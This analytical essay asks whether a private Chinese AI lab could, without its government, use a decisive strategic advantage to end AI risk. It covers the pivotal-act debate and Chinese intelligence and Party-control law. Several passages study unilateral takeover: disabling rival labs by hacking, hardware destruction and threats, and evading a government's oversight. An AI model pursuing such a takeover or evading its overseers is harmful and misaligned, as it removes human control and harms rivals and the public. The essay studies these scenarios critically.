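# Chinese party-state control over private AI companies, and whether any of them could secure an exit from AI risk alone

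## What a private exit is and what a company would need for it

Private companies build most of China's best-known artificial intelligence systems. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba began as an online marketplace and Baidu as a search engine. All of them operate under the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads. The party-state has many ways to direct, delay or stop a company. The reach of those powers matters for business and trade, and also for a question raised in the literature on catastrophic risk. Could one company, far ahead of everyone else, end the dangerous period of AI development by itself, and could a Chinese company do so without its government?

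Under China's Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, a business is private if Chinese citizens control it, whether through their shares or in practice. A company can meet that test even if it has a state fund among its shareholders and a Party branch among its staff. Private ownership lets founders keep profits, choose products and hire whom they like, but it comes with no promise that the party-state will leave any part of the business alone. Because Chinese courts also work under Party leadership, a founder who falls out with the authorities has no independent judge to turn to.

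Five bodies hold most of the powers that matter here:

- The Party centre, meaning the Central Committee and above it the Politburo and its Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, sets policy and can overrule any ministry.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and developers submit their public AI services to it.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and hosts the office that reviews foreign investment for risks to national security.
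- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service.

### Where the idea of an exit comes from

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, argues that AI governance should aim for existential security. This is a condition in which the chance of AI destroying humanity or its prospects is negligible, either permanently or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully. Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year accumulates to about 63 per cent over a century, so the group looks for arrangements that can be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years.

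It discusses three ways of getting there. Governments could jointly ban dangerous development. Developers and governments could push defensive technology ahead of offensive technology and keep it ahead. Or whoever first builds transformative AI could use it to stop anyone else from building one, which the group calls an "AI leviathan". The builder of a leviathan would not need an agreement among rivals, since it could impose the ban alone, by force or by extraordinarily skilful diplomacy.

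A partial precedent is the four years after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell proposed that Americans use that time to force other countries to disarm and put the bomb under international control. Albert Einstein thought a preventive war of that kind would require a ground invasion and then generations of policing the Soviet Union. The United States never tried it. The monopoly also belonged to a government with an army, and the physicists who built the bomb could not have carried out Russell's plan themselves.

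Such a plan requires a technological lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, gives his meaning as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the notion is relative, since a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

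Bostrom argues that AI could produce such a lead because its capabilities might improve very quickly. Leading technical projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a system's capability doubled every year, a rival six months behind would have about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubled every month, the same rival would have less than 2 per cent. A modest lead in time is therefore decisive only if progress is very fast.

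Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, doubted that it would. He argued that new technology usually spreads, and that small groups with an edge usually sell or lease their technology because it is worth more at scale. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. One reader objected that a project could instead overpower a well-chosen part of the economy, or steal. Christiano replied that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. His reply applies especially well to China, though he was not writing about it.

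People who worry about AI risk often call the plan to use such a lead a "pivotal act". On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, the term covers only events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or make a good outcome drastically more likely. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) set out an argument he had heard from dozens of people for one kind of pivotal act. According to this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, could cause human extinction if its makers fail to align it with human values. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AGI to disable the other projects, for instance by destroying their hardware.

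Critch accepted the two premises, with a small amendment, but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a company would have startling capabilities long before it had AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the field. He also argued that even planning to shut rivals down would do damage, because rivals who heard of the plan would fear for their property and safety and race harder. One commenter objected that governments had seen alarming demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, and had not banned it. He thought acting alone, despite its drawbacks, was many times more likely to succeed. Critch developed his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which recommends that many people and institutions bring about the pivotal change together.

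The disagreement matters for Chinese companies because the influential outsiders they could enlist are primarily Chinese officials. A company that took Critch's advice might well do more good than one that acted alone, but it would no longer be acting independently of the state.

Later planning documents still consider a company acting alone. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they demand. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and in Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years. The burden falls on a leading company only in Plan C, where it spends its own lead of two to nine months making its systems safe enough to take over the work. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a playbook for an imaginary developer, Magma, whose sole objective is to minimise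 the risk of a takeover by AI or by people. The exercise assumes that Magma is free to choose that objective and to stick to it under pressure.

### The definition, and three grades of independence

In a private exit, one company acts independently of any government and uses a decisive strategic advantage in AI to end the period of acute AI risk. A company that makes its own models safe, publishes its methods or lobbies for a treaty does something worthwhile but does not end the risk, since other developers can carry on. Having the world's best model does not end the risk either. Grace notes that an AI could outperform everyone and still confer no strategic advantage if many parties control its copies. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy of the model.

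Independence is the harder part of the definition because it comes in degrees, and an argument that rules out one degree may not rule out another.

A company might act without the state's knowledge. Officials could know that it exists, trains large models and employs famous people, as long as they missed that its system had become decisive and that its managers meant to use it. Bostrom took this possibility seriously. In a passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023), he wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He expected them to start once prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be close, and thought that a state could then have any sufficiently advanced project "promptly nationalized". Tracking only the leading project would be easier,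 because it would probably be among the few with the most resources. Carrigan objects that Bostrom wrote as though technology firms were not already bound up with the national security apparatus, an objection that applies at least as strongly to China.

A company might instead act with the state's tolerance. In this case, officials understand enough to step in but choose not to, perhaps because they find the project useful, underrate it, or cannot agree among themselves. The company makes its own decisions only for as long as the officials hold back. They have a strong reason to intervene just as its lead becomes decisive, since a company able to prevail over all its rivals could also prevail over the officials. This grade of exit therefore requires officials to misjudge the moment or trust the company a great deal.

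A company might also act against the state's will, carrying on after the authorities order it to stop. It would then have to defeat or evade its own government before it could do anything about the rest of the world. A commenter on Grace's summary offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of small groups overthrowing empires, and Cortés did sail for Mexico after the governor of Cuba had revoked his commission. But the sea separated him from the governor, and he soon asked the Spanish king for approval. A company with its offices, staff and data centres in Hangzhou or Beijing has no such distance from its government.

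An exit is a state exit if officials order a company to act, or take over its project and act through it, even if private engineers wrote all the code. State money alone does not make it a state exit. The distinction depends on who decides to use the system against other projects, and on what terms. A founder who persuades the Party leadership and then acts on its mandate has helped bring about a state exit.

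### Five things the company would need

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, lists the challenges an American national project would face if it tried to gain control over AI worldwide. It would have to keep its lead, prevent theft and proliferation, avoid war, overcome limits on hardware and software, keep control of its own systems, and turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other actors. Barnett and Scher consider some of these so difficult that the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous, and they favour an internationally agreed halt. A private company would face most of the same challenges without a state behind it. Any exit requires keeping the AI under control, which no ministry can grant or withhold. The other requirements come down to computing power, money, key researchers,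 uninterrupted development and freedom to use the finished system, all of which the party-state can affect.

The need for computing power has changed more than any other requirement since Bostrom wrote. In the passage Carrigan reprints, AI research "requires only a personal computer", which is why a small secret project seemed possible. Barnett and Scher write that training a leading model now takes many thousands of advanced chips, and they think rivals can probably see such projects fairly well, though that could change. A company needs the chips, the buildings and the electricity, and anyone who supplies or licenses these learns roughly what it is doing. This creates the most difficulty for a company attempting an exit without the state's knowledge.

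A company would also need enough money to pay for the chips. Convergence Analysis put the cost of training a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and expected it to rise. The money can come from a parent company's profits, investors or customers, but most investors lack the patience for an exit, because the company must at some point stop selling its best system and keep it for itself.

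Few people can do the work, and Bostrom thought a government could identify most of them without much trouble. Critch also worries about recruitment, because the staff of a company planning to disable its rivals must accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and some of them will leave and talk. The company has to retain its researchers and keep them cooperative and discreet, possibly for years.

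Uninterrupted development matters because the lead is short. If it is two to nine months, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, an investigation, a suspended licence or a detained founder could use it all up, even if no one banned the work. Theft would also erase the lead. Convergence Analysis points out that AI models, unlike bombs, can be copied once they exist, and a reader of Grace's summary asked why a government able to watch a project's code would not run the code itself. One reply was that it might lack the right computers. So the company must protect its weights from its own state as well as from foreign ones.

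Finally, the company would need the freedom to use the system, including abroad. Chinese companies still trail the leading American ones, and shutting down every laboratory in China would not end the risk if those in California kept running. The methods Critch lists, which include hacking competitors, destroying their hardware, threatening them and running mass media campaigns against them, would all have to work across borders. They would also have to keep working. A commenter on his post observed that after a single strike on the world's AI chips, governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The defender of unilateral action agreed that such a strike would not be enough without some way to stop new chips from being made. Foreign governments could also sabotage the project, and a company acting against the will of its own state could not count on that state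 for protection.

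## The National Intelligence Law and the duty to assist

Foreign governments that distrust Chinese technology companies often point to the National Intelligence Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law on 27 June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. It took effect the day after it was adopted. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March 2026, still follows the 2018 version. The law matters for a private exit because a company that cannot keep its model weights from the state has no secure lead over it.

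### What the law requires

In the official Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law. They must also keep any secrets they learn about that work, and the state promises to protect those who help. Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to lawfully use the methods, means and channels their work requires, inside China and abroad. Article 14 lets the agencies invoke the Article 7 duty by turning to government bodies, organisations and citizens for the support, assistance and cooperation they need while lawfully carrying out intelligence work.

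Translations of Article 14 differ in strength because the verb *yaoqiu* can mean either "ask" or "require". Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, uses "may demand", while *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper from the Canadian intelligence service, uses "request".

Other articles give officers specific powers. Under Article 16, they may enter restricted premises, question people, and read or take away files, materials and articles, after getting approval and showing identification. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and set up their own workplaces and equipment if necessary. Article 15 permits technical surveillance after a strict approval procedure. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work, or leaks state secrets connected with it, risks a warning or up to 15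 days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

The law also sets limits. The words "in accordance with law" or "lawfully" qualify all three of the main articles, although *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), a rough English version on the National People's Congress website, leaves them out of Article 10. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed or abuse their powers or to leak trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. The agencies must return what they requisition and pay for its use, and the state compensates organisations that lose property by helping.

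A company can cite these clauses when it argues with officers, but they give it no reliable way to win. Article 27 lets anyone report an agency that oversteps and requires whoever receives the report to investigate promptly and reply, but it does not mention a court. Tanner thought companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. "In accordance with law" is also a weak limit by itself, because it constrains an agency only where another law forbids what the agency wants to do, and the related security laws mostly add further duties.

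### The laws around it

Five of those laws matter most for a technology company:

- The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and private organisations to help the government and its intelligence services with security matters when ordered, according to ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 bulletin from the US government's counter-intelligence centre.
- The Counter-Espionage Law has since 2014 barred organisations from refusing information or evidence to espionage investigators, as China Justice Observer (2020) sets out, and a 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage to include obtaining or supplying any documents, data, materials or items that concern national security.
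- The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term that covers businesses using any public or private network, to cooperate with the police and state security, and amendments in force since January 2026 raised the penalties in the law while leaving operators' obligations as they were, according to Ruan (2026), in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to handle data according to its importance to state security and to follow extra rules before sending it abroad.
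- The State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in February 2024 with effect from 1 May, according to Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, obliges citizens and companies to protect state secrets and, as Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, explains in a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, adds a looser category of "work secrets" whose release could do harm.

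The security services already receive some paperwork from AI companies under the Data Security Law. Under measures that took effect on 20 August 2026, companies that process "important data" must assess their data risks every year and submit the report within 20 working days of finishing it, and regulators share these reports with the state security authorities, according to the National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026). Official commentary on the measures mentions AI model training as a change that could call for an extra assessment. But the reports cover how companies handle data, so an official could read one closely without learning that a model had become powerful enough to matter strategically.

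Officials decide what counts as intelligence, and they can do so after the event. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign firms by the large Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, describes a former manager of an agricultural company, surnamed Zhu, who sold five types of parent rice seed to a foreign buyer that the authorities regarded as a spy agency. Secrecy officials classified the seeds as intelligence. In January 2024 a court in Hefei sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and 17 other people received administrative penalties. Officials could presumably classify model weights as intelligence too.

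### How far the duty reaches

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing, saw the 2017 law as a shift from defence to offence. The Counter-Espionage Law had obliged companies to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law obliged them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. He was more concerned about its combination of a positive duty to help with very vague terms than about its powers of entry, questioning and requisition, which he did not think were new because earlier laws contained similar ones. The law does not define "intelligence", and Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which includes economic, technological and cultural matters. It also leaves unclear whether merely failing to help counts as obstruction.

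The US bulletin takes the same view and also uses Tanner's word "affirmative" for the duties, though it states that it is not legal advice. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further than the bulletin and beyond the text of Article 7. It claims that the Party announced in 2017 that it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets, so the only prudent response is to treat all of them as potential collectors. It also argues that law cannot constrain a party that holds itself above the law. If that is right, the Party could compel companies just as well without Article 7.

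The drafting history supports both a broad and a narrow reading of the duty. A May 2017 draft required enterprises and social groups, among others, to help, while the final text refers only to "organisations". Tanner took this as a concession but doubted it would help companies much, because officers could still approach their staff as citizens. Carlsson thinks the legislators deliberately chose a word that covers every kind of organisation.

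Jeremy Daum, a researcher on Chinese law at Yale, is the best-known defender of a narrower reading. He argued in 2024 that it is far from clear that Article 7 was intended to make people actively help gather information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since the penalties are for obstruction. Any help also has to be lawful, which may bring in other statutes such as the one on personal information. Article 11 is probably the best guide to what the agencies are supposed to collect, and it concerns conduct that endangers China's security and that foreigners carry out, direct, fund or collude in.

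When the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect, Daum told AFP that its vague definitions gave the authorities more room and would discourage Chinese citizens from contact with foreigners (Hong Kong Free Press, *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect*, 2023). He also accepted that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 means.

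Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, had a commercial reason to want the narrow reading. The Financial Times reported in March 2019 that Huawei had commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun and filed it with the US communications regulator. The opinion, dated May 2018, held that the law's jurisdiction did not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Also in March 2019, Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged the duty to assist but said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

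The independence of Zhong Lun's opinion is doubtful. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that the firm's founding partner was also deputy secretary of its Party organisation. Huawei had the London firm Clifford Chance review the opinion, but Clifford Chance stated that its review should not be read as a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, answered Zhong Lun in a March 2019 paper, arguing that the law's wording matters less than the lack of any means to refuse. In a note reproduced in *Huawei* (2019), a blog post on the dispute, he wrote that he did not find Zhong Lun's opinion convincing, and added that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported Huawei's position. Carlsson similarly thinks that power relations and custom make it hard for companies to resist the authorities, so the 2017 law made little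 practical difference to Chinese citizens.

For a laboratory inside China, Clarke's point seems decisive. Even Daum accepts that a direct request would be hard to resist, so most of the remaining disagreement is about what the law's text requires. That question matters more to foreign governments deciding whether to trust a Chinese company's local subsidiary.

### A request for model weights

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has finished its most capable model and kept the weights private, and officers from the local state security bureau ask for a copy.

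Article 5 assigns intelligence work to the state security organs, police intelligence units and military intelligence, so their officers have the standing to ask for assistance. The CAC and MOFCOM are not on the list and would have to rely on their own rules. The officers need approval before they take materials away, but the law does not specify who gives it, and no article requires a judge's warrant. Tanner reported that a corporate security specialist feared officials would show their badges at a Beijing office and demand technical cooperation.

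The company's lawyer might ask what the weights have to do with intelligence. If Daum is right about Article 11, the officers should be able to point to a foreign threat, such as suspected foreign spies in the laboratory. If Tanner is right, they need only Article 2, which lists economic development and "other major interests" of the state among the things that intelligence work protects. A leading AI model easily fits that description. The lawyer could argue that the weights are unrelated to intelligence, but the officers would judge that argument themselves.

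The company could insist on seeing the officers' papers and argue that handing over a copy goes beyond the "necessary" help that Article 14 allows, but it has no clear right to refuse outright. Trade secrecy would not help much, because Article 19 forbids officers to leak trade secrets but not to receive them. If the engineers did nothing, the officers might call that obstruction and detain them for up to 15 days. If the officers described the visit as an espionage investigation, the Counter-Espionage Law would expressly forbid the company to refuse.

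Even after a laboratory handed over its model's weights, the agencies might lack the computers or the skill to run the model. Article 14 would then let them ask the laboratory's engineers to help, and Article 17 would let them use its buildings during that work. It is unclear whether the "communications equipment" covered by Article 17 includes a cluster of AI chips. The agencies would have to return requisitioned property, but they could give back the premises and still keep a copy of the weights.

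An appeal would be slow and probably useless. The company could report the officers under Article 27, but the law has no procedure for suspending a demand while a complaint is pending. If the officers punished an engineer, he could try to contest the penalty under China's general administrative law. By then the officers might well have the weights, and any court that heard his case would work under Party leadership. Tanner contrasted this with the United States, where companies and foundations have often challenged intelligence requests and their confidentiality clauses in federal court.

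The company could tell almost nobody about its assistance. Article 7 requires it to protect any secrets of intelligence work that it learns, and Article 29 punishes leaks of state secrets connected with that work. Neither has an exception for directors, investors, customers or foreign regulators. A foreign government that had licensed the model might therefore never learn that Chinese intelligence held a copy. Other developers and the public also could not hold the state to any promise about how it would use the model.

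Storing the only copy abroad would not obviously solve the problem. In Zhong Lun's opinion, the law would not apply to a foreign subsidiary, but Carlsson argues that a Chinese parent company can instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate, and that staff abroad may have relatives or property in China that officials can use as leverage. Either way, the founder and most of the engineers would still be in Hangzhou.

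### The public record and the limits of the law

There is no publicly documented use of the National Intelligence Law against an AI company, and Carlsson's review of the law's consequences for business names no use against any company. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the intelligence agencies have left AI companies alone, because the law forbids anyone who receives a request from revealing secrets of the intelligence work. Without such cases, claims about what the agencies have already taken from DeepSeek or Alibaba under the law are inferences from the agencies' powers.

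The security services have acted openly against other kinds of business. According to the Zhong Lun guide, the state security bureau in Suzhou and two other agencies took public action at the end of 2022 against Capvision, a consulting firm that connected clients with industry experts. The authorities said some of Capvision's clients had close ties to foreign governments, militaries and intelligence agencies, and ordered the firm to correct its practices. In 2023 officials also raided or questioned staff at the due diligence company Mintz Group and the consultancy Bain. These cases concerned what companies were passing to foreigners, the defensive side of Tanner's distinction. They show that state security officers will publicly confront a private company when they want others to notice.

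In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, publicly called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). This suggests the ministry doesn't consider its existing powers sufficient for this.

The National Intelligence Law is broad. It lets officers obtain a company's weights, call on its engineers and keep the matter secret, but no article lets them appoint a manager, choose a research goal, halt a training run, veto a release or take shares in the company. Article 18 lets the agencies ask border officials to let their own people or goods through without the usual checks, but not to stop a founder from leaving. Departure bans, which come up in the case of Manus, and the filing of models with the CAC rest on other rules.

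A company visited under this law could therefore keep developing its next model, but it would have lost its exclusive hold on the current one, and the state would know much more about what it could do. That would end any attempt to act without officials' knowledge, but it would not by itself stop a company from acting if officials tolerated it. To take direct control, officials would need a stronger law, possibly the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the legislature amended in August 2026. It lets the Standing Committee put the economy on a war footing when the country's sovereignty, unification, territorial integrity or security is under threat.

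## Communist Party organisations inside private technology companies

Most large private companies in China contain a party organisation, a branch or committee of the Communist Party members who work there, which the press usually calls a party cell. It is part of the Party and reports to a Party body outside the company. Intelligence officers can only ask a company for something they know it has, and Party members on its staff are well placed to tell them.

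### What the rules require

Article 30 of the Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, whoever owns it. *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Aifang Ma, 2024), a Peking University study, reports that a branch can become a general branch with 50 members or more and a committee with more than 100. Where a company has fewer than three members, they can form a joint branch with members in nearby firms, as six members from five internet companies did in Dezhou, Shandong province, in 2020. Article 33 makes party organisations in private companies responsible for carrying out Party policy, guiding and supervising the company's compliance with the law, uniting the staff, protecting their rights and promoting the company's healthy development. These duties do not include voting on what the company makes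 or how it spends its money.

The Company Law has covered party organisations since 1994. Its current Article 18, formerly Article 19, leaves their form and activities to the Party constitution and requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions". Those conditions include money, since a 2014 notice lets companies count their party organisations' costs as a management expense.

*Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (Kai von Carnap, 2025) describes party organisations as mandatory since a 2005 amendment to the Company Law. Ma reports, however, that some companies with enough party members have no branch, because nobody suitable will serve as secretary or because an employee's membership is still registered at a previous workplace. Officials have seldom punished these companies, but they press much harder on companies that are economically important or that publish content.

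In a state-owned company, the board must consult the Party committee before deciding major issues, one person is supposed to serve as both board chairman and Party secretary, and higher Party bodies control senior appointments. Since 2017, the agency that supervises state companies has made them write the Party's role into their charters.

Private companies do not have to follow these procedures, but many have changed their charters too. About 5 per cent of listed private companies had done so in 2018 and almost half by 2022. Some 82 per cent of those companies simply copied the Company Law's wording. The rest gave the Party wider powers, most often in finance, where a third of the amended charters did so.

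### What they do at Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu

Alibaba's Party organisation is unusually well documented because its secretary wrote an essay about it. The company was founded in 1999 and set up its first Party branch a year later. In 2018 Shao Xiaofeng, secretary of the group's Party committee, reported more than 7,000 members in over 200 branches. His essay appeared in *Secretarial Work*, a magazine of the Central Committee's General Office. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Matthew Johnson, 2023), a Hoover Institution study, relies heavily on it.

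Shao led a criminal investigation brigade in the Hangzhou police before joining Alibaba in 2005. A year later he became special assistant to its founder, Jack Ma. By his own account, he later took part in decisions on strategy, business direction and risk. He also convened the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers that chooses most of the board. He wrote that Party members held most key management posts and were three times as likely as other staff to rank among the company's best employees.

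Johnson concludes that the Party's authority reaches the top of Alibaba, though he acknowledges that Shao may have overstated his own importance. Shao was also a longtime associate of Jack Ma and a wealthy executive, so it is hard to tell which of his positions gave him his influence.

The Party's chain of command can differ from the company's. Alibaba (Beijing) Software Services belongs to the Hangzhou-based group, but, according to Johnson, its party organisation answers to a Party work committee in Beijing, which controls leadership appointments, discipline and evaluations there.

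At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, Party members formed a branch in 2014 and a committee in 2017, which had branches in content review, public affairs and technical support. In 2020 the Beijing office of the CAC, the internet regulator, had the company set up a content security committee in which Party members acted as gatekeepers. It also told ByteDance to combine the posts of Party secretary, editor-in-chief and vice-president. Zhang Fuping, the editor-in-chief, had appeared in public as Party secretary since a 2018 crackdown on the company's content.

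Communist Party members at Baidu formed a branch in 2005, which became a committee in 2011. In 2022, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, was a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. Aifang Ma writes that company party organisations recommend entrepreneurs for such bodies, which have little power but give them access to policymakers.

Most of the work is more routine. Party organisations hold study sessions on the leaders' speeches, recruit new members and recommend members for managerial and technical posts. At 37 Interactive Entertainment, an online games company, 46 per cent of senior managers were Party members. The new party organisation at Yuewen, an online reading platform, made it a priority to recruit the company's co-founder and chief editor into the Party.

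Party organisations also act as liaisons, passing on staff grievances and telling local Party bodies about the company's difficulties, such as trouble with hiring or unfair competition. For internet companies, the local body is usually an Internet Sector Party Committee, a type of committee that exists in no other industry. Its leader also runs the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so in effect the Party organisation in an internet company reports to the company's regulator.

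### Who leads them, and whether they vote

A Party organisation in a private company has no seat or vote on the board, so its influence depends on the other jobs its members hold. In 2021 senior managers served as Party secretary in 76.7 per cent of 722 internet companies that the cyberspace administrations had listed as important. Elliott Zaagman, an executive coach, wrote for Australia's Lowy Institute in 2018 that employees of leading technology companies had told him their chief executives' role as head of the Party committee was receiving more emphasis.

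Researchers visited four private companies in Guangdong province in September 2023. They also read the Party's central policy documents, compared the charters of listed companies, and interviewed managers, whom they did not record because the subject is sensitive. At CVTE, an electronics manufacturer with 1,700 Party members among 6,000 employees, and at NetEase, a large internet company, neither the chief executive nor any director sat on the Party committee, but the committee members held senior management jobs. CVTE's secretary was its chief strategic resources officer, and NetEase's was one of twelve vice-presidents. In both companies the head of human resources handled the Party's organisational work.

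Party members in private technology companies elect their secretary, whereas higher Party bodies appoint the secretary of a large state-owned company. However, a document from 2000 lets a higher Party body send or name the leaders if conditions for an election "are not ready", a phrase it does not define. Guidance from 2012 suggests that companies invite the secretary to important meetings.

Some Party officials do sit on boards. Zhang joined the board of Beijing Douyin Information Service, a ByteDance subsidiary, in April 2021, alongside a CAC official whose seat came with a special management share. Zhang could vote there as a director, not as Party secretary.

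### Counting party organisations

Published figures on how many private companies have a party organisation seem to conflict, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 73 per cent | Private companies of all sizes with a party organisation, 2017 |
| 92 per cent | The 500 largest private companies, 2020 |
| 85 per cent | 89 private companies among the top 100 internet firms of 2020, counted by Ma from public reports |
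| Above 90 per cent | An average across sectors, given by von Carnap without a definition |
| 1.6 million | Party organisations in private companies in 2023, according to official figures that von Carnap cites |

The first two percentages are consistent, since large companies employ more party members and attract more official attention. The share for all private companies rose from 6 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2010.

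The 1.6 million figure counts organisations and cannot be converted into a share of companies, because some companies have many organisations and some organisations serve several companies. Alibaba alone had more than 200 branches, while the branch in Dezhou served five companies. The average above 90 per cent is the least useful figure, because von Carnap does not explain whether it covers every company or only those with at least three party members. If it covers only the latter, the share of all private companies with a party organisation could be much lower.

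Ma's count is the most transparent one for technology companies. She checked the websites of the top 100 internet firms, found Party activities on only 18 of them, and searched news sites for the rest. She identified party organisations at 87 of the 100 firms, and at 76 of the 89 that were private. The other 13 private firms may have ones that they do not advertise. All of the top 30 firms had a party organisation, and most of the 76 private firms formed theirs in or after 2013, the year after Xi Jinping became Party leader.

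Whether a company had a party organisation depended less on its size than on what it did. Nearly all the private firms ranked between 91st and 100th had one, and many of them ran online services for the public. The 13 firms without one seldom published content. One of the 13, the games company Kunlun Tech, earned about 70 per cent of its revenue abroad. A company with a popular Chinese chatbot is probably in the group that officials press hardest, because its product generates text for the public.

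### Control, or signalling and liaison

Johnson sees party organisations as instruments of control. He describes them as a parallel system of governance and argues that companies under Xi are "no longer private in any meaningful sense of the word". The mechanism he describes is plausible. New members swear to carry out the Party's decisions and keep its secrets, and the Party's discipline commission can detain members who disobey, without involving a court. A manager who is also a party member therefore answers to a second authority that can impose much harsher penalties than dismissal.

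Johnson's evidence is weaker on whether party organisations change companies' decisions. He reports that Alibaba has sold cloud services to the police and built a study app for the Party, but a company with no party organisation might do the same for the money or to please officials. He works mostly from Party documents and other Chinese public sources, and acknowledges that nobody can independently verify them.

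Other evidence suggests that companies use party organisations to signal loyalty and to benefit their business. As an example of the advantages of emphasising allegiance, Zaagman quotes Xu Zewei, a Party member and the founder of the financial technology company 91finance, who told the Financial Times that Party work had "always been very good for corporate development". Ma finds that companies with a party organisation get simpler procedures for bank loans. Zhou Hongyi, the president of the security software company 360 Group, is not a Party member, but his company has had a party organisation since 2011 and he joined the national advisory conference in 2018. In 2022 he proposed there that Chinese cities build digital security services, which 360 Group was well placed to sell.

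The Guangdong researchers heard much the same at smaller companies. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a biotechnology company, said its party organisation was mainly symbolic. At a family-owned resort company, the Party secretary was the director of arts and decorations. NetEase's managers also denied that the Party influenced commercial decisions, but its party organisation had guided a team that checked news and advertising around two Party congresses and made more than 200 suggestions. The researchers concluded that the Party was present everywhere but that its influence varied with a company's size, industry and ownership.

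Shao was writing for a Party magazine, so he had reason to exaggerate his committee's power. NetEase has American shareholders, and its managers were talking to foreign academics, so they had reason to play down the Party's role.

Alibaba's case is evidence against the view that Party committees control company strategy. When the authorities wanted to stop its affiliate Ant Group from selling shares in late 2020, they used the securities regulator. If the Party committee had already controlled the group's strategy, the sale should not have got that far. Signalling loyalty through Party work also has limits, since two decades of it did not spare Alibaba a fine of 18.228 billion yuan in 2021. On this evidence, a Party organisation gives officials information and some influence over appointments, but not a board's control over strategy.

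### DeepSeek and a secret project

There is no known public record of a Party organisation at DeepSeek. Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025), a profile of the company compiled from Chinese records, lists its owners, managers and leading engineers as of January 2025 but mentions no Party post. It counts 139 research and development staff, mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, and reports that all researchers answered directly to the founder, Liang Wenfeng.

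At least three of the 139 are almost certainly Party members, so the membership threshold in the Party constitution is unlikely to have prevented a branch from forming. A branch could exist without publicity. The Hangzhou company had only four employees registered for social insurance, which suggests that most of the staff were on another company's payroll. A branch could be registered there instead.

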